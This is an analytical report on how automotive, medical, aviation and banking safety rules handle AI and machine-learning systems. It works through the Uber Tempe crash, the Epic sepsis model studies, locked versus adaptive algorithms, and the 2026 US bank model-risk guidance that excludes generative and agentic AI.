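A car that adjusted its own weights while driving would skip the two middle steps. The scope clause of PAS 8800 does not exclude such a car, and the introduction states that the document is "not restricted to specific AI methods". But none of the clause headings concerns learning inside the vehicle. The maker of an adaptive car would be in scope and would have to work out a safety argument without a dedicated procedure. TR 5469 is more explicit, since it excludes learning in service from levels A1 to C.

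### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

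| Seconds before impact | Driving system and operator |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; her predicted path switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will move along the next lane |
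| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

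The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it tracked them consistently.

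Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or too abruptly, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator at the start of the delay. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

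The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

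### Which standard covers each failure

In 2018 only ISO 26262 was in force. The first version of ISO 21448 came out about ten months after the crash, and PAS 8800 more than six years after it. Both later documents also cover only systems in series production vehicles, and Uber's was an experimental system added to a production car. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, could act against safety defects, for instance through a recall, but it had no standard for automated driving. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have it.

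The table therefore covers a hypothetical case in which a maker puts the same design into a production car and applies all three documents as they stand today. "Yes" means that a document's scope includes the failure, not that the maker would have found it.

| Failure | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recognising the woman as a pedestrian | No, because nothing malfunctioned | Yes | Yes, if the classifier was a learned model |
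| Discarding her track at each reclassification | Only if this was a programming error | Yes, if it was a design choice | Only if tracking is part of the AI system |
| Not expecting people to cross away from a crosswalk | No | Yes | Only in part, because it leaves hazard analysis to other standards |
| Suppressing braking for a second | No | Yes | No, because this was a fixed rule |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Only the conflict between the two systems | Yes | No |
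| An operator watching television | In part, as foreseeable misuse | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | In part, through its guidance on preventing misuse |

Applying ISO 26262 alone would have caught very little. Most of the failures fall under ISO 21448, and some would have been easy to find. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A team looking for situations that the software could not handle would very probably have noticed that it did not account for people crossing there. The discarded tracks would have been harder to spot, because that fault only matters when the software keeps reclassifying an object.

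After the crash, Uber changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep each object's history when its classification changed, and brake without the earlier delay. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber had changed the design of a system that was working as intended, which supports treating the failures as insufficiencies.

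Which of the two older standards covers the discarded tracks depends on the specification, because the code could be identical in either case. If the designers had meant the system to follow every moving object and the code lost the track by mistake, ISO 26262 would cover it as a software fault. According to the NTSB, however, the design itself excluded the history of objects whose classification changed, which makes the problem an insufficiency.

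Dividing hazards by cause can also hide a trade-off. Uber and Volvo regarded their two systems as incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. ISO 26262 covers such interactions between electronic systems. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking removed them, so an engineer who looked only at malfunctions could have counted the change as an improvement. But it also removed the best protection against errors by Uber's classifier, which ISO 21448 covers. An engineer would have had to consider both causes together to see the trade-off. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority.

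The operator's inattention had been foreseeable too. In 2017, Salay and colleagues described drivers who stop monitoring because they think the automation is smarter than it is. They noted that ISO 26262 already required makers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but argued for a broader definition of a hazard because automation can also erode a driver's skill without any misuse. The NTSB later pointed to research showing that people monitor an automated system less well the more rarely it fails.

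None of the three scope clauses fits Uber's management of the test programme very well. The company had no dedicated safety manager, had cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely reviewed the footage from its in-car cameras. ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 have requirements for managing safety, but these concern developing a product. Documents that require a complete safety argument, such as the US standard UL 4600 and newer regulations on automated driving, come closer to covering these failings.

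### New boundaries between the standards

Together, the three documents cover nearly every technical failure at Tempe. ISO 21448 was a real gain because manufacturers who follow it must look for dangerous situations in which nothing is broken. The additional standards have closed most of the gap that ISO 26262 left, but they have also created new boundaries, and engineers on either side of one may assume that someone else has done the work.

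The most serious gap lies between the vehicle and its AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the component, such as a maximum error rate. Engineers are supposed to derive those targets from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper finds that they cannot yet do so for level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. If that is right, a maker could follow PAS 8800 and still not know how many pedestrians the classifier is allowed to miss.

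Each system also has an internal boundary, because a learned model always has ordinary software and hardware around it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) covers a fairly easy case, an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. It first identifies which parts can stay under ISO 26262, and it assigns the AI system and its models to PAS 8800. It sets ISO 21448 aside because the system has no complex sensors. This division worked, and the boundaries between the parts were clear. Uber's tracking software is harder to place because it used the classifier's output and passed its own predictions to the part that planned the car's path. Two teams could reasonably disagree about whether it was part of the AI system.

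Using a language model in a vehicle also divides assurance work between companies. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) separates upstream assurance, which involves the company providing the model, from downstream assurance by the engineers who build it into a car. In one of its examples, the car steers too late because the model is slow to respond. The paper finds the existing solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such cases. It also notes that PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model act in line with human values. If the model runs on a remote server, PAS 8800 does not cover its development, even if the model influences the steering.

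*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends evaluating the three standards together. The Tempe case supports this, since the decision about Volvo's brakes looks sensible under one standard and dangerous under another. However, a joint evaluation still needs a target for acceptable risk to start from.

### The revision of PAS 8800

On 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing PAS 8800, ISO decided to revise it, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It first planned to split the document into parts that would remain publicly available specifications. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* kept the old scope and all its exclusions, and the committee abandoned that project on 16 March.

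By then ISO had received a proposal for a different series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts as projects for full International Standards. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its application. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. In June, ISO also began work on a technical report about applying the current PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

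The new series is to address undesired behaviour "due to AI errors", a phrase that replaces the list of output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An engineer would no longer have to determine which of those causes made a network miss a pedestrian to know that the standard applies. However, if Part 1's definition of an AI error requires a departure from a specification, the old difficulty with nominal performance could return.

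The registered scopes still exclude mopeds and systems unique to special vehicles, but they omit the earlier exclusions for AI outside the vehicle and for tools that use AI. The projects are at an early stage, and the committee could still restore both exclusions.

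## Medical and aviation rules built around frozen models

Medical device law does not exclude software for having learned from data. By September 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Regulators approve a particular design for sale, and a significant change to that design requires another review. This works for a frozen model, but an adaptive system may need a new review every time it learns.

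The US legal definition of a medical device also excludes some software that advises doctors, so a learned tool can reach patients without any review of its design.

### When a US device needs a new review

Most devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA regulations require a new submission before the maker significantly changes the design, components, manufacturing method or intended use. For a design change, the test is whether it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker makes the initial decision by comparing the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so several small changes can add up to a significant one.

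The system works when engineers make changes in batches, because a company that ships two updates a year can assess each one. But suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and adjusts its weights after every confirmed diagnosis. At a busy hospital, it might change forty times a day. No single adjustment would matter much, but after some months the program might fail to flag a scan that the cleared version would have flagged. The maker could not say when the change became significant without testing every version. If each hospital's copy learned separately, each hospital would soon have a different device.

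Under the FDA's quality rules, a design change obliges a maker to verify a device again after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that generative AI's performance can drift without such a change. A simple frozen classifier's performance can also drift when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to admit different patients, but neither triggers this requirement.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

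In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output after an update. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms. The FDA also proposed letting manufacturers describe some future changes in advance, an idea that became the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

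A "locked" model is defined as one that gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use, but newer systems can have one of these properties without the other. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that generative products may be intended to give variable outputs for the same input. A language model can do this with frozen weights if it picks each word partly at random. Other systems look things up in outside sources. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) criticises the locked/adaptive distinction for failing to represent such systems properly.

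| System | Do the weights change in use? | Does the same input give the same output? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier | No | Yes |
| Frozen language model that picks words partly at random | No | Not always |
| Frozen model that searches a live medical database | No | Only until the database changes |
| Adaptive image classifier | Yes | Only until the next update |

The two middle rows are awkward for a reviewer because the manufacturer can truthfully call the model frozen, even though a test result from March may not match what a doctor sees in June.

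### Has the FDA authorised an adaptive device?

In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported the remark and described the AI devices then on the market as locked.

The FDA does not appear to have repeated or corrected this statement, so it is unclear whether it still holds in December 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that little has changed. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies*, published in November 2026, describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance on PCCPs as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The Medical Futurist found no device on the September 2026 list that used generative AI or a large language model. But a device can be adaptive without being generative, and that count did not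 cover whether any of the 1,614 devices learns in use.

The answer also depends on what counts as AI. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump system whose dosing algorithm starts from the wearer's body weight and then keeps adjusting to their insulin needs. Many engineers would call this adaptive control, an older tradition that Ladkin criticizes ISO/IEC TR 5469 for neglecting. The iLet suggests that the FDA can accept adaptation when it is confined to a narrow task and the maker can test how the algorithm adapts. It is much less clear how a maker would test adaptation in a neural network that can change any of its weights.

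### Significant change in Europe and Asia

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, and a significant change can require a new assessment. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from Team-NB (the European association of notified bodies) and its German counterpart, applies this to devices that learn in service. It states that notified bodies do not currently consider these devices "certifiable" unless the maker takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of the original validation.

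That exception could be useful for limited kinds of learning. If a heart monitor may only move its alarm threshold between two fixed values, the maker can test the whole range in advance. The weights of a large network have too many possible combinations to test this way.

The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* (2023) comes close to Team-NB's position in practice, though it sounds more permissive. Continuous learning is "not ruled out", but a notified body would have to approve every update that changes performance and safety, and the agency expects a network that changes its weights in use to change its performance in most cases. Its reason is partly liability. Device law depends on always being able to say who is responsible for a malfunction, which is harder if the algorithm has changed since the maker wrote the instructions.

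Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) compared the EU's Medical Device Regulation with 76 standards and guidance documents in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. They found no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after release, and thought this might lead makers to freeze their models. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that makers often already freeze their models to avoid the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. One member of this group works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from easier updates, but Atmaca's mostly academic group reached a similar view of the rules.

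Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" can also require a new assessment. Under an amendment adopted in July 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to devices until August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the device regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but point out that such plans cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, not open-ended learning.

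China is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) reports that the national regulator prohibits adaptive learning in service and requires makers to lock the algorithm. Makers normally have to submit changes to the algorithm itself for review. If they have only added training data, the need for review depends on whether performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount.

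The Chinese test for new data is definite, but statistical significance depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the change. A trivial difference can require a submission if the test set is very large, and a serious loss of accuracy may not show up in a small one. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025).

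### How IEC 62304 handles learned components

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, sets out how makers should develop and maintain that software. The current text dates from 2006, with a 2015 amendment, and has no requirements specific to machine learning.

The standard puts software into one of three safety classes according to the harm it could contribute to. When choosing the class, the maker must assume that the software will fail. A learned detector's accuracy and opacity therefore don't affect its class.

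The maker runs into trouble later, when it has to divide the software into parts and write a detailed design for each of the smallest ones. The Johner Institute, a medical software consultancy, doubts that this makes sense even for ordinary code, since the smallest parts are by definition those the maker does not break down further. The requirement is even harder to meet for a neural network, because the developers chose the architecture and the training method but not the individual weights.

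IEC 62304 has a separate route for components that lack a proper development record, called "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). It lets makers use operating systems and open-source libraries that nobody wrote for medical use. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, argue that a model from another company qualifies too, whether the device includes it as a library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data. The maker would then have to:

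- specify what the model must do, how well, and on what hardware;
- plan how to integrate it and test it within the device;
- analyse the hazards it could contribute to;
- keep checking the faults its developer publishes, in case any of them affects safety;
- repeat the risk analysis when the model changes.

This is a sensible way to control an opaque component, and people who know the medical use do most of the work. Stirbu and colleagues also want the model's developer to document its input data, design and outputs. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't report a trial on a real device. The duty to check published faults suits an operating system with a public bug list, but a model may fail on a group of patients that nobody has tested, and no list would include that fault.

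The SOUP route also works badly for a component that learns in service. IEC 62304 requires configuration management, a record of which version of each part is in the product. Stirbu and colleagues note that a stored version of a model will not reproduce its results once the model has learned from different data. They also propose putting training data and experiments under version control, which medical regulations had not covered by 2021.

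The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a second edition of IEC 62304 might not be published until 2029. Its first committee draft, in 2025, drew nearly 1,500 comments. Other documents, such as an IEC draft on testing AI-enabled devices, may fill part of the gap before then. The German standards body, DIN, published that draft as *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and it was open for public comment until September.

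In June 2026 ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply the general risk management standard for medical devices to machine learning. According to the introduction to ISO's final draft, a model may need retraining, either at planned intervals or continuously with each new patient's data. The scope clause excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. This almost reverses the locked/adaptive distinction, because a classifier that never stops learning is in scope while a language model is excluded even if its weights never change.

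### Software that US law does not count as a device

All of these rules apply only to medical devices. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition. One is clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. To fall outside the definition, a function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
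2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion keeps image-reading AI within device law. The fourth is the hardest for other learned tools to meet. A maker can describe the training data, the general method and the test results, but a doctor still cannot work out from that description why a neural network gave a particular patient a high score.

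None of the criteria depends on whether the software is frozen. If a function meets all four, the FDA's change trigger does not apply, and a hospital could in principle let the function learn continuously. This gap for adaptive systems is much larger than any in the device rules, although the law still allows the FDA to regulate such a function if it is likely to cause serious harm.

The FDA read the exemption narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify, and neither did an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. In January 2026 the agency loosened this reading, saying it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. Urgent alerts are still hard to fit within the exemption because clinicians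 may not have time to review the basis for them.

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and a notified body must usually assess it. But hospitals that build devices for their own use are exempt from that assessment if no equivalent is on sale. A proposed reform would let them pass such devices to other hospitals in some circumstances. Freyer and colleagues warn that commercial developers could use this to supply software under a hospital's name without undergoing the assessment themselves.

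The US has also not settled how to regulate models that hospitals build. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Gottlieb opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

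### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that predicts sepsis and offered it to its customers. Hundreds of hospitals used it, though the FDA had not reviewed it as a device. Epic had fitted the fairly simple statistical model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

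*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The retrospective study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, which was within the range Epic recommended.

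| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases with an alert | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Specificity, the share of other stays without an alert | 83% |
| Share of alerts that were followed by sepsis | 12% |
| Stays with at least one alert | 6,971, or 18% |
| Area under the curve | 0.63 |

The area under the curve, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. The model identified 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but it missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases while producing alerts for nearly one patient in five.

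The study covered one hospital system, and its result depends on how the researchers defined the start of sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, but the number of stays makes the gap hard to explain by chance, and an independent test before the model was widely used might well have found it. A device review might still have missed it, because the FDA authorises many AI devices based on past data. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a study in which fewer than one in five devices had been evaluated prospectively or at multiple sites.

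In 2022, Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The FDA classed sepsis alarms as medical devices in guidance issued the same year, and in April 2024 it authorised a competing AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis. From January 2025, federal rules required suppliers of certified health records software to disclose how they had developed and tested their predictive tools. The US health department proposed removing those requirements at the end of 2025.

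### Offline and online learning in aviation

Aviation authorities also treat frozen models as the case they can handle, and the FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI on the same basis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 that covers only offline learning, where training ends before approval. From November 2025 to February 2026, EASA consulted on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The industry's process standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the US) also covers models trained offline, and was still unpublished when the consultation opened. A flight controller that kept adapting in the air would be outside all of this work. Aviation probably loses less than medicine by freezing its models, since the physics of flight is more stable than a hospital's mix of patients, but a runway-detection camera may still encounter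 new lighting or markings.

### What freezing a model buys and what it costs

The main benefit of a frozen model is that people can test it and rely on the result. In the Michigan study, researchers could compare ten months of scores with patients' outcomes, and other hospitals using the same version had reason to pay attention to the results. If the model had kept learning during that time, the study would have measured an average of many models, none of them still in use by publication. Freezing makes such a test possible but does not guarantee one, and hospitals had been using Epic's model for years before the study appeared.

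The same model also shows a drawback of rules that require review only when the design changes. A second 2021 paper by Wong and colleagues, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of the spurious alerts. Nobody had changed the design, so such a rule would not have called for a review. However, the study counted alerts rather than errors, and some of the increase must have reflected sicker patients.

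Slower decay is better documented. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance for nine more years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A doctor who uses a fixed threshold would therefore get more and more false alarms. The overestimation is fairly easy to correct by rescaling the scores, without letting the model learn in service.

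An adaptive model would not necessarily do better. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the record may show a patient who never developed sepsis. A model that learns from such records will learn to treat the same warning signs as harmless, and the more effective its alerts are, the more misleading its new training data becomes. A maker who retrains offline has the same problem but can check for it before releasing the new version.

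The evidence therefore supports freezing a model between updates, but not leaving it frozen for years because an update is too expensive to submit. It also supports checking performance in service even if the design hasn't changed. Training the revised model at each hospital, as Epic advises, should make it fit that hospital's patients better. But every site would then have a different frozen model, so other hospitals could no longer learn much about their own version from a study like the one in Michigan.

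## Bank model guidance that excludes AI by name

Since April 2026, US bank model guidance has covered most machine learning, including models that keep retraining, but it excludes generative AI (which produces new text, images or code) and agentic AI. Medical and aviation rules instead separate learned systems mainly by whether they change after approval.

A large bank uses models to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much it could lose and spot fraudulent payments. US supervisors publish guidance on how a bank should check its own models, and examiners look at how well it does so. Supervisors approve individual models only in some cases, such as models that calculate a bank's capital. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the first version of the guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted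 it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

### Model risk and how banks control it

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model, which may come from decisions based on its output. Even an accurate model can create this risk, for example if a bank uses a model of car loan defaults to price mortgages.

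Before a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, reviewers assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. If all the data came from years of low unemployment, they would ask how the estimates would hold up in a recession. When checking the theory behind a model is impractical, the agencies suggest comparing it with other models or using interpretability measures, which indicate which inputs drive a result. Both methods work on a learned model that nobody can read line by line.

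Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. If 45 do, and similar gaps keep appearing, the bank may need to adjust the model, recalibrate it (re-estimate its parameters from newer data) or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes outside the model that could make it less reliable, such as the bank starting to lend to self-employed people, who hardly feature in the original data.

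All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a flaw, the independence to report it and the influence to get it fixed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may well find a flaw but probably cannot stop the release.

A bank is meant to do more work on models that are more material. It rates materiality by a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to record that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

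These controls suit learned systems much better than IEC 61508 does. A bank does not have to trace a model's design to a written requirement and can judge the model largely by its results. It has plenty of results to use because thousands of borrowers repay or default every year, whereas a factory tries to prevent the accidents that would show its press camera had missed someone.

### A narrower definition of "model"

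The 2011 definition was broad enough to cover most calculations in a bank. The agencies narrowed it in 2026.

| Part of the definition | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | Any quantitative method, system or approach | Only a complex one |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
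| What it produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
| Named exclusions | None | Simple arithmetic; deterministic rule-based processes and software with no such theories behind them |

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the change seems intended to reduce the number of systems covered and to help banks that were unsure whether some of their tools triggered the full set of expectations. It should reduce the number, but it may not help the unsure banks, because the agencies do not define "complex". For example, a traditional credit scorecard adds up points for about ten facts, such as years in the same job. A clerk could do the sum by hand, but a statistician chose the points by analysing past loans. The scorecard was plainly a model in 2011, but a bank could now argue that it is or is not one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's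 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so examiners cannot use that to settle the question.

Dropping "mathematical" probably matters less. It could exclude a program that uses optimisation, but no statistics or economics, to find the cheapest route for refilling cash machines.

The definition of model risk has also narrowed. The 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general and mentioned damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 text refers to financial consequences. Under the newer definition, a model that turns down good borrowers clearly poses model risk only if the bank loses money as a result.

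The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The same credit model can therefore be in scope at a large bank and largely out of scope at a smaller one.

### The four sentences of footnote 3

The agencies exclude AI in a footnote to the definition. They call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving", then put them outside the scope, using the words "as such" to give novelty as the reason. They do not mention how much harm these models could do or how hard they are to test, and they give no date or condition for ending the exclusion. By contrast, ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows an AI component to leave Class III once researchers find adequate methods for it.

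The third sentence leaves the choice of controls to the bank, whose own risk management and governance practices should guide what is appropriate for "any tools, processes, or systems not covered in this document". That phrase is much broader than AI and would include spreadsheets and hand-written rules.

In the last sentence, the agencies apply the principles to traditional statistical models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". This keeps most machine learning in scope, even though the main definition does not mention it.

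The agencies do not define "generative" or "agentic" in the guidance. The OCC's covering bulletin repeats only the first two sentences of the footnote. A bank manager who read only the bulletin would learn that generative AI was out of scope, but not that the agencies still expected the bank to decide on controls for it.

### Sorting five systems

These are five systems that one bank might run side by side.

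| System | Position under the 2026 guidance | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that adds up loans by branch | Out, as simple arithmetic | Other spreadsheets contain statistical forecasts |
| A gradient-boosted credit score | In, as AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Very little |
| A language model that extracts income figures for that score | Out, as generative AI | Its output feeds a model that is in scope |
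| A rule-based agent that pays invoices | Out | Whether it is out as a set of rules or as agentic AI |
| A fraud model that retrains every night | In | When a retrained version needs validation |

The spreadsheet is excluded because of the calculation it performs. If an analyst adds a sheet that forecasts next year's losses from unemployment figures, that sheet applies a statistical theory and may be a model, depending on what counts as complex.

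Gradient boosting combines hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A credit score built this way is learned, complex and statistical, and it produces a number. The bank can apply every control to it, although reviewers must rely on interpretability measures and comparisons because nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once.

It is less clear how the guidance applies to the language model, which reads applicants' payslips and passes their annual income to the credit score. If the language model mistakes a monthly salary of $4,000 for a weekly one, the credit score receives an income of $208,000 instead of $48,000. It then rates the applicant as much safer than they are, even though it is working as designed. Under the guidance, testing a model can include a critical assessment of its inputs, and banks should consider how models depend on each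 other. A careful validator of the credit score would therefore compare a sample of the extracted incomes with the payslips. But the guidance does not call for anyone to validate the language model itself, or to retest it when its supplier releases a new version.

The same bank might have used an older extractor, trained only to find and label the fields on a form. It would be AI but not generative AI, so the footnote's last sentence would seem to keep it in scope. Two tools that do the same job and make the same mistakes could therefore be treated differently. A bank could still object that copying a figure from a payslip does not produce an "estimate".

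The payment agent follows written rules, paying an invoice if the amount matches an order and a manager has approved the supplier. It uses no statistical, economic or financial theory, so it is not a model. Some people would also call it agentic, since it carries out transactions without a person confirming each one. The OCC (2026) describes a similar system as a "rules-based agent" in its November framework for examiners. The exclusion for non-models removes tools that seem too simple to need the guidance, and the exclusion for agentic AI removes tools that seem too new, but an agent excluded for either reason can still send money to the wrong account.

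The fraud model, an adaptive system retrained each night, shows the clearest difference between banking and medicine, where each retrained version might need a new review. Under the bank guidance, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", and the timing of later validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The agencies do not explain whether each night's version counts as a new model. A bank could reasonably validate the retraining procedure once, then automatically test every new version on a fixed set of past payments and reject any that misses too many known frauds.

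A fraud model that blocks payments by itself is probably not agentic in the sense the agencies meant, because automatic blocking of suspicious card payments is much older than the current interest in agents. But the agencies did not define the term, so a bank that wanted the model out of scope could argue that it is agentic.

An adaptive fraud model is therefore in scope while a frozen language model is out, much as in the medical document ISO/TS 24971-2.

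### What it means to be excluded from non-binding guidance

The exclusion changes very little formally. Whether a bank's system is a credit score or a chatbot, the agencies do not criticise the bank for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance also has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, so a bank loses no legal benefit when its system is excluded.

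For excluded models, the bank loses a description of good practice that its supervisors have endorsed. The head of validation can cite the guidance when asking for two months to test a credit score. For a language model, that person has to rely on the bank's own policy, and a business unit that wants to launch the product next week may have more say over what that policy requires.

IBM, which sells AI governance software, expects closer scrutiny of the boundary between covered and excluded systems. Examiners have a reason to check it, since a bank might label a system "generative" to avoid validating it. But banks have little incentive to do so when validation is not enforceable for covered systems either.

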